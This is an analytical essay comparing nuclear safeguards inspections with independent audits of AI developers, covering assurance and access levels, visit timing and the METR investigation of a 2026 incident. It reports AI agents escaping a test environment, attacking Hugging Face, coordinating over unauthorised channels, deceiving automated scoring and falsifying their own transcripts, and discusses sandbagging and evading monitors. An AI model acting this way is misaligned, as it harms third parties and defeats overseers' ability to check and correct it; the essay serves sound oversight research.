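Inspectors need to check nuclear material more often if somebody could quickly use it in a weapon. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month. When inspectors could not meet this goal in Iran, the IAEA (2025) reported that verification of the country's declared stock was overdue. An outsider could therefore see that the last clean result was too old by the agency's own standard, even without evidence that uranium had gone missing.

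The agency can then set a target, such as a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, so that everyone knows in advance how much assurance a clean result will provide. AI evaluators have no agreed targets of this kind. They could set one for computing power, for example a 90% chance of detecting within a month any undeclared training run above a certain size. A tendency to deceive has no agreed unit of measurement, so they cannot yet set a target for it.

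### What the IAEA is prepared to conclude

The IAEA separates what its inspectors found from what it concludes. They usually find "no indication" of something, such as diversion. Whether the agency can conclude more than that depends on how much it was able to examine. *The IAEAs Safeguards Statement for 2000*, reproduced by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), reports no indication that anyone had diverted material placed under safeguards, and concludes from this that the material remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. That conclusion did not cover material that a state had never declared.

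For 2024 the IAEA issued several forms of conclusion, for the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

| Conclusion for 2024 | Basis | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, with the evaluation complete | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Comprehensive agreement, but no Protocol, or an evaluation still in progress | 92 |
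| Material or other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities (or, in the five nuclear-weapon states, left safeguards as agreed) | Agreements covering only certain items or selected facilities | 8 |
| None | Outdated agreements for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 |

To reach the first of these, known as the broader conclusion, the agency must find no indication of three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The second conclusion does not cover undeclared material or activities across the country, so it can be true of a state with a secret plant that uses none of the declared material. In June 2025, for example, the head of the IAEA reported the agency's conclusion that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted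 until the early 2000s. Accurate accounts for Iran's declared plants would not have ruled that programme out.

The IAEA no longer draws a conclusion for the 15 states because their agreements use a 1974 text that suspends the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out checks there. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion. The lack of one does not necessarily mean that a state was under suspicion. An agency less careful about its wording could have said that it had found no sign of diversion in any of the 15.

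In 2025 inspectors found nothing in Ukraine that raised concern about weapons, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA still could not draw the broader conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some of the declared material. In Iran it drew no conclusion at all about material at several facilities.

AI evaluators could easily adopt this vocabulary. "We found no sabotage in the systems that the developer opened to us" corresponds to the conclusion about declared material. "There is no sign of sabotage anywhere in the company" corresponds to the broader conclusion and needs evidence about systems the developer did not mention. An evaluator that could not examine enough to support either statement could say it had reached no conclusion. Even the broader conclusion is not proof. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary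 that absolute assurance is impossible, and describes its aim as giving "credible assurances".

### Iraq, 2002–2003

Inspectors in Iraq had some of the strongest legal powers any inspectors have held, and governments went to war despite their findings on nuclear weapons. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave the inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or person in the country. They could arrive without notice, seal off an area and interview scientists without Iraqi officials present. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons work, and a separate UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, Blix's commission alone had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites.

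On March 7 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His inspectors had also tested specific allegations and found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged, and that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, not for enriching uranium. Results like these are stronger evidence than a search that finds nothing, because they remove some of the reasons for suspicion.

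Blix's position was less clear. Iraq said it had destroyed its large stocks of chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it could not produce adequate records. Blix told the Council that it should not assume the missing weapons existed, but that it could not rule them out either. His inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them.

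The American government rejected the nuclear finding. Vice President Dick Cheney said on March 16 that ElBaradei was wrong, and argued that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. The agency had indeed missed a secret Iraqi programme before 1991, but that failure was poor evidence of how likely inspectors were to detect one now that they could go anywhere. France, Germany and Russia heard the same reports and wanted inspections to continue, but the invasion began on March 20.

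Bayes' rule shows how far the disagreement could have been honest. Take a government that was 90% sure Iraq had an active programme. If it believed the inspections had an 80% chance of finding a programme if there was one, the clean result should have lowered its confidence to 64%. If it put that chance at only 30%, it could have remained 86% sure. Lowering its confidence below 10% would have required a detection chance of almost 99%. A government could therefore have rationally doubted the result, but if it considered the inspections thorough, it should have become less certain that Iraq had a programme.

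After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led search team of more than a thousand people, controlled the territory and could question captured officials. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, an intention that searches of buildings would probably not have revealed.

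ElBaradei was right, but this does not prove that his inspectors would probably have found a programme if one had existed. There was none to find, so careless inspectors would have reported the same thing. Better evidence for their methods is that they could choose any site, take samples and follow up tips from intelligence agencies. Blix later said that searches of sites suggested by those agencies had turned up anything in only three cases, none of them involving weapons of mass destruction.

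Legal powers can make a clean result more reliable, but governments can still reject it. In Iraq's case, Security Council members had never agreed what result would be enough, so each could set its own standard after hearing the findings. Iraq had also secretly destroyed weapons without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. An AI developer that deletes its agents' transcripts could have the same problem even if the agents did nothing wrong.

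### Assurance levels for AI audits

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are the closest thing to an agreed standard for AI.

| Level | What auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on company information | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
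| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Bayes' rule helps explain why reliance on the company matters. Suppose an audit would find a certain problem 80% of the time at a company that hides nothing, but never at one that is hiding it. If half the companies with the problem would hide it, the overall detection probability is 40%, and a clean result lowers a 10% risk of the problem only to about 6%. Better tests of whatever the company chooses to show would raise the 80%, but they would still miss the problem at companies that hide it. The higher assurance levels are meant to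 address those cases by having auditors check what they would otherwise assume.

An IAEA conclusion about "declared" or "all" material mainly describes what it covers, whereas an assurance level mainly describes how far auditors could check what they were told. Readers need both kinds of information, because auditors could examine one of ten monitoring systems rigorously and know nothing about the other nine. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope as well as their level, and to list the assumptions behind their conclusions so that readers can tell when a change at the company has made a conclusion out of date.

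Unlike the IAEA's verification levels, the AALs have no known detection probabilities. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit would find a serious problem. A developer's senior managers could test this by planting harmless faults, such as a gap in the monitoring or a model with a hidden objective, and counting how many the auditors find. If the auditors found all 20 of 20 planted faults, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that such audits find at least about 86% of similar faults. Faults that a company had worked hard to conceal might be much harder to find.

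## Who decides what is examined

The choice of what to examine partly determines the result. Under voluntary access, the developer chooses the examiner and also chooses, or must at least agree to, what is examined. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats.

A legal right of access would let the inspector make some of these choices. The effect would depend on what developers now leave out, which outsiders can rarely see. An investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 is an exception, because the investigators published its terms along with their findings.

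### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On July 28 METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

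The team was due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. After the team asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6. It invited them again on August 15 and 16 to fill gaps they had pointed out. The team published their report on August 26.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It said that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the system the agents later used to communicate, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The transcripts supported the end date, and Hugging Face gave the same date for cutting the agents off. The team relied on OpenAI for the start date, because checking it was out of scope. Nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training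 since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both periods were out of scope.

The agreement also fixed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how their reasoning changed, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. Three questions that METR had proposed were missing: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

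The access also fell short of the proposal, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised.

| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts, and a copy of the agents' main message board |
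| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope, like the question of how the behaviour arose |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen this way cannot show how typical the intruders were. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It selected these by a simpler rule, which covered any agent in the hacking test that had used the main message board between July 7 and July 13.

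The investigators then tested whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. This check relied on a copy of the message board that OpenAI had also supplied, but not on OpenAI's description of how it had chosen the transcripts.

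On the third visit, the team also learned that a recurring word in the messages was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that coordinated much of the work. The team had thought it was the name of a project phase.

### What the investigation could and could not establish

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Earlier accounts had described an attempt to steal the test answers, but the transcripts suggested that the agents already had a way to produce answers. They had also put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions. Outsiders could hardly have learned any of this without the agents'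 written reasoning.

The team could not investigate some leads because they fell outside the agreed scope. For example, a researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took instructions from one another.

The choice of dates weakened even the evidence about the days it covered. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained small alterations by the agents. The investigators found these easy to spot but could not rule out subtler ones. By July 19, the agents had gained enough control of the system holding the message board to edit or delete messages fairly easily, and OpenAI made the copy of the board on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board in any important way, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those last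 days.

The largest gap was the research model, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The investigators could not prompt it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct kind of experiment. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the same model would still cheat on a task it could complete.

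The team also had far more material than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were three million, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about a century to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team could not rule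 out that it had misled them deliberately. Inspectors with a court order would have had the same transcripts and too few people to read them, though they might have had more than six days.

Critics thought the team too small and its scope too narrow. They asked why the investigation excluded the days when agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own systems, and they objected to using one of the participating models to analyse the attack. Some denied that the investigation was independent, since OpenAI had set the terms and could redact non-public information. Others thought a limited outside report was much better than only the company's own account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report, published the same day, left out the specific prompt the company had given the agents.

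The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves. They stood by their conclusions, said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. This praise has some merit. During August, OpenAI tripled the time on site and supplied more than four times as many transcripts, but the questions and dates stayed as the two sides had agreed in July. The investigators could get more evidence on their existing questions, but they could not add new ones that the evidence suggested. A legal right to follow up would have made the most difference here, because an inspector could have asked for the training records and the transcripts from after July 13.

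### Whether the model tested is the model in use

Most evaluators send text to a model over the internet and receive text back, so they have to trust the developer about which model produced it. Even if the developer is honest, the tested model may differ from the one people use, because training may continue after the test and the finished product may have different instructions, filters and tools. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on expanding access, warn that a model can change so much in the month before its release that the evaluators' version no longer represents the released model.

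In its late 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used evidence about an earlier version of the model to adjust an estimate for the final one. To check whether faulty test tasks had lowered the model's score, METR read through failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint, identified seven faulty tasks, and left them out of the final model's results. It reasonably assumed that the same tasks were faulty for both versions. Leaving them out raised the length of task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The difference did not affect METR's conclusion about risk.

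METR (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI let it test the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. This arrangement is better, but a remote evaluator still has to trust the developer that a checkpoint is final.

An inspector could compare hashes to check whether customers are using the same model that evaluators tested. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes completely if even one number in the file changes. Evaluators would record the hash of the weights they tested, and an inspector inside the company would later calculate the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely change the behaviour. The inspector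 would also have to compare the filters, instructions and tools around the model, because these can change how the same weights behave.

Evaluators without access to the servers can send the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare the replies. This would expose a large difference but could easily miss a rare one. If the two versions differ on one prompt in 10,000, a comparison of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it.

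### METR's assurance checklist

Evaluators also need facts about a model's history that they cannot get from testing. METR often reads a model's chain of thought to see whether the model is underperforming on purpose. This works only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and an evaluator cannot tell that from the reasoning.

For its evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that wider access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

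The published evaluation did not give the checklist's exact wording. Lucas Sato, who discussed the redactions on METR's behalf, thought this was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". But METR later gave a similar list to Anthropic and published it in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has ten assumptions, including these:

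- The developer did not train the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model does not do so much computation between one visible word and the next that it could reason about complex matters without writing anything down.
- The developer did not penalise the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform deliberately at any point in training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have caught it.
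- METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance that the developer has seen internally.

To help check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see them, so that many knowledgeable readers would have the chance to notice a false one. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

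METR's follow-up questions uncovered one error. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The error appears to have come from miscommunication inside the company, which detailed questions are good at exposing. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models was low.

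In October 2025, METR said publicly that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances in a table and said it was assuming they were true without having verified them. One was that OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company. The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol again used OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

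A developer could game such a list without lying. Several of the assumptions concern what the developer knows, such as having "no known reasons" to think the test results misleading. A developer that has not looked for such reasons can truthfully confirm this. The item on deliberate underperformance is better, because it also requires the developer to have run monitoring that should have detected it. An inspector with a right to see training records could check the developer's answer against them, much as nuclear inspectors check a declaration against a plant's operating records.

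### Three levels of access

Evaluators could negotiate access more easily if they and developers had standard terms for it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, each covering the model itself, information about it, and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the option to switch off filters | Topics in the training data, the instructions and tools given to the model, statements about internal test results, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and models with low risk |
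| AL2 | As AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities of possible next words, and the filters' responses | As AL1, plus detailed settings and a full description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with much greater capabilities than their predecessors |
| AL3 | White-box, with full access to internal activity and freer kinds of further training | As AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the rules on which employees can use the model | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

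They match the three access levels to three standards in a European code of practice, and think developers could clearly offer AL2 already. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

One kind of access cannot simply replace another. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find by prompting a model, even for an evaluator who has all of its training data. An evaluator with only a few days cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documents. In the August investigation at OpenAI, the team had unusually rich records of the incident but no access to the model that had caused most of it. None of the three levels describes that combination, which is a good reason for evaluators to report each kind of access separately.

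The levels are meant to describe access, and the developer chooses which level to grant. Charnock and colleagues say that a company need not give the same level of access for every model, or for every kind of information about one model. The levels also apply to a model that somebody has already selected for testing. A developer could give evaluators AL3 access to its newest public model without telling them about a stronger one that it uses only internally.

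### Models the public never uses

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest argument for examining models that stay inside the company. Outside testing limited to models on their way to release would have missed the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that nobody independent had seriously examined the systems whose weaknesses allowed agents to escape. METR wants periodic outside assessments of internal use, although it says it did not design its own pilot with four developers to provide robust accountability.

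Some dangers also arise before release, because a model could speed up AI research or escape its developer's control while it is still used only internally. In its forecasts for OpenAI, METR has had to allow for the possibility that the company was using models as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max some time before releasing it. With regular access to OpenAI's internal models, METR could have measured how capable they were instead of relying on assumptions.

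Evaluators can find problems in intermediate checkpoints that later training hides or removes. During its 2025 review, METR learned that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called a "deceptive AI" persona. Anthropic gave METR evidence about the problem and its attempts to fix it, and let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint. An evaluator who had seen only the finished model might have noticed nothing unusual, and would not have known to ask whether the fix had removed the tendency or only its visible signs.

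Developers have good reasons to object to testing every model. A large training run produces many checkpoints, most of which lead nowhere, and early ones can behave so badly that nobody would release them. A research model may also reveal more about a company's plans than any product does. Inspectors could concentrate on models that have internet access, can change the company's code or run in large numbers, and pick a few others at random. But outside access to internal records is still highly limited, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so an evaluator would usually have to rely on the developer for the list of models to choose from, much as nuclear inspectors once relied on governments for their lists.

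### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. IAEA inspectors checked the declared uranium fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it where Iraq said it was. During the 1980s Iraq was also building a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors could walk past these buildings on their way to the fuel, but they did not go inside them on routine visits.

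The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it was not in the habit of using that power against a member in good standing, and it had little information about where to look. Each clean result was accurate for the fuel the inspectors had counted, but outsiders took it as reassurance about the whole country.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to open any location that inspectors named and give up anything related to nuclear weapons. This greatly widened what inspectors could examine, but access alone was not enough. In May the first team visited Tarmiya, the site of Iraq's main enrichment plant, and could not tell what the plant was for. The Iraqis used large electromagnets to separate uranium, a method that the United States had given up soon after the Second World War, so few inspectors had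 reason to expect it.

The inspectors got the missing information from intelligence. An Iraqi defector described the method, specialists recognised equipment in photographs, and American satellites tracked Iraqi attempts to move it. In late June inspectors used this information to find trucks carrying parts of the magnets near Fallujah. They photographed the trucks even though soldiers fired over their heads, and in July Iraq admitted that the programme existed. Two months later another team seized documents about the design of a weapon, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

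Even with these powers, inspectors did not uncover everything. In August 1995 a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq revealed only then that in 1990 it had planned to remove the declared fuel from IAEA safeguards and use it to build a single bomb before the next inspections could stop it. Inspectors had checked that fuel in November 1990 and correctly found all of it in place, but they could not learn from a count what the government intended to do with it.

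For AI, the kind of leads that came from the defector and the satellite may have to come from people outside the developer. According to Forlini, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. On July 15, an AI inspector with wide powers would have had no particular reason to look at that hacking test. A victim's report, a whistleblower or an unexplained rise in computing use could give an inspector a reason to look.

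### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex southeast of Tehran. By 2004 outside analysts suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons there. Iran had declared no nuclear material at the site, so routine inspections did not cover it. In January 2005 Iran let the IAEA in as a "transparency" measure, meaning that it did so voluntarily and accepted no duty to grant access. The inspectors had identified four areas of interest. Iran let them choose one area and asked them to keep the number of buildings small, and they chose five buildings. They could move freely in and around those five, and they found no suspicious equipment and no trace of nuclear material. In November, after further requests, Iran let them visit buildings in another area, and they again found nothing.

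In 2011 the IAEA explained why these visits might have missed something. Member states had since told it about a building at Parchin where Iran was said to have installed a large steel chamber for explosives experiments in 2000. The agency had chosen its areas of interest in 2005 from satellite pictures, and none included that building. Iran had limited the visits, but even if it had opened all four areas in January 2005, the inspectors would have missed the building because they did not yet know about it.

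The IAEA asked to visit the building early in 2012. Iran refused for more than three years, and satellite pictures from that period showed demolition work and the removal of soil around it. The agency gained access in September 2015, under an arrangement connected with a wider nuclear deal. Its director general saw no chamber inside. Iranian staff took samples under the agency's monitoring, with no inspectors present, according to Iran's nuclear organisation.

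The laboratory found two particles that appeared to be man-made uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. It added that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. The two clean results from 2005 still held for the buildings inspectors had visited, but they provided almost no evidence about this one.

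A firmer legal right would have helped most in 2012. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, so the IAEA could no longer use it to request samples from a location the agency named. The agency could still have demanded a special inspection under the older agreement, but never did. If inspectors had reached the building within days of asking, they could have taken samples before most of the demolition. They would still have needed the tip from member states to know which building to ask for. Their powers also mainly covered nuclear material, and scientists can test a bomb's explosives with a harmless metal in place of the uranium. Even with prompt access, the inspectors might have found a chamber and no uranium, and Iran could then have argued that the chamber was outside the agency's authority.

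## How long access lasts

Evaluators with little time examine too little. A longer visit lets them examine more, but even a thorough examination covers only the models and practices the developer has at the time, so the findings start to go out of date as soon as the evaluators leave.

A European code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found in their paper on expanding access that actual access ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. These figures may not be typical, because many developers publish none. Miclchen also compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. Ticong (2026) reports a later case in *Anthropic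 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, in which Britain's AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
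| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI | None |

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Apollo, for example, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

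A few extra days of access can make a large difference because preparation takes up much of the access period. Suppose an evaluator needs 12 working days to build and debug a new test. With 15 working days of access, the evaluator has three left to run it, and with 20, eight. With only three working days of access, the evaluator can't finish building the test, so can't start running it.

Developers sometimes report hours of work instead. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, governments and other outsiders spent "thousands of hours" attacking the models' safeguards, according to the company's account in Quartz (2026). Two thousand hours could mean one person working for a year or 50 people working for a week. The 50 people would try more attacks in that week but have less time to think about why the first ones failed.

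### How quickly a result ages

Developers often give their agents new tools, change their monitoring or start using a new model internally. Any of these changes can make an earlier finding out of date. As an illustration, suppose such changes arrive at random, once every 30 days on average. The probability that nothing has changed t days after the evaluators leave is then:

probability of no change = e^(−t/30)

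After a week this probability is 79%, and after 30 days it is 37%. After 90 days, when three changes would be expected, it is e^(−3), or about 5%. Someone reading a quarterly report would therefore usually be reading about a system that had since changed. Averaged over the quarter, the latest examination would match the current system only 32% of the time. Monthly examinations would raise this to 63%, and weekly ones to 89%.

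Whether a finding stays true after the model changes depends on how likely each change is to introduce a new fault. In the earlier example, a good examination with a clean result lowered the risk of sabotage from 10% to about 2%. If each later change has a 2% chance of introducing the same problem, and none removes it, the risk rises to about 8% after 90 days. After 180 days it is about 13%, which is higher than before the examination.

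Real changes are less regular than this and probably cluster around new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Some changes are improvements. Anthropic fixed one monitoring weakness so quickly that METR's finding was out of date almost at once. If developers told evaluators about every material change, readers would at least know which findings to stop relying on.

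### Fixed, flexible and continuous assessments

An assessment of fixed length is the easiest to arrange, because both sides can plan staff time and security around it, but it is also the most likely to leave questions unanswered. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues write that a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding, because they might not finish the planned work. OpenAI avoided this problem in August 2026 by extending a two-day investigation to six days, though it was not obliged to do so.

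A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests or answering each question to a certain level of confidence. They can spend longer on a system that turns out to be complicated, but the cost is harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. A maximum length would limit the cost but bring back some of the problems of a deadline. The findings also start to go out of date when the evaluators leave, as they do after a fixed assessment.

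With continuous access, evaluators can examine changes as they happen and check that a repair still works months later. They also don't have to relearn the company's systems for each visit. Charnock and colleagues think AI is changing fast enough to justify continuous access already. Anthropic has promised this arrangement, but it takes up skilled evaluators' time and requires the developer to supervise them all year.

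### Scheduled, triggered and surprise visits

If evaluators are not there continuously, the timing of their visits affects what they can find.

| Timing | What it is good at detecting | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, for example every three months | Earlier faults that the developer has not fixed, and gradual changes in its practices | Staff can tidy records and change their behaviour before the visit |
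| Triggered by an event | New risks from a stronger model, wider permissions for agents or a failed safeguard | The developer usually has to report the event, and harm may already have occurred |
| Unannounced | How people and systems work on an ordinary day | Staff must help at short notice, and the visit may disrupt training |

Suppose a company switches off a slow monitoring system whenever its computers are busy, which happens on one day in ten. It makes sure the monitor is running for every scheduled visit, so those visits never reveal the problem. A surprise visit has a 10% chance of falling on a day when the monitor is off. Twelve surprise visits a year, on independently chosen days, have a 72% chance of finding the monitor off at least once. The possibility of a surprise visit may also persuade the company to leave the monitor on.

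Developers have practical reasons to resist surprise visits: they may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and find staff to supervise them, and they might have to pause or alter a large training run. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. They also think surprise adds little when the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance. It therefore matters more for an incident log, which a company can alter overnight, than for a large model, which would take longer to retrain.

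Evaluators could avoid much of the disruption if the developer vetted them and prepared their equipment in advance. The developer would then know who might come, but not when they would come or what they would ask to see.

### Resident inspectors

Some American industries already work under permanent inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners continuously on site at those with assets above $500 billion. Meat plants may slaughter animals for human food only while a federal inspector is present.

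The meat inspection rule is the strictest, because production must stop if the inspector is absent. A reactor keeps running when its inspectors go home, and they can examine only a small part of the plant on any day. Federal regulations give reactor inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors can therefore make surprise checks without the delays that a visiting team would cause.

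An AI developer is perhaps most like a bank, because much of the evidence is in records and in what employees know. An equivalent of the meat rule would forbid a company to start a large training run without an evaluator present. That would give evaluators great influence, but a shortage of them could also stop work.

Inspectors stationed at a company for a long time can become less independent. They may soften a finding to avoid embarrassing people they see every day, or because they hope to work for the company later. They may also get used to practices that would alarm a newcomer.

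Even without such pressures, long access does not ensure that inspectors pursue the evidence they have. OCC examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its employees were opening accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017 the OCC's own review found that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and had not followed them up properly. This does not prove that the examiners had grown too close to the bank.

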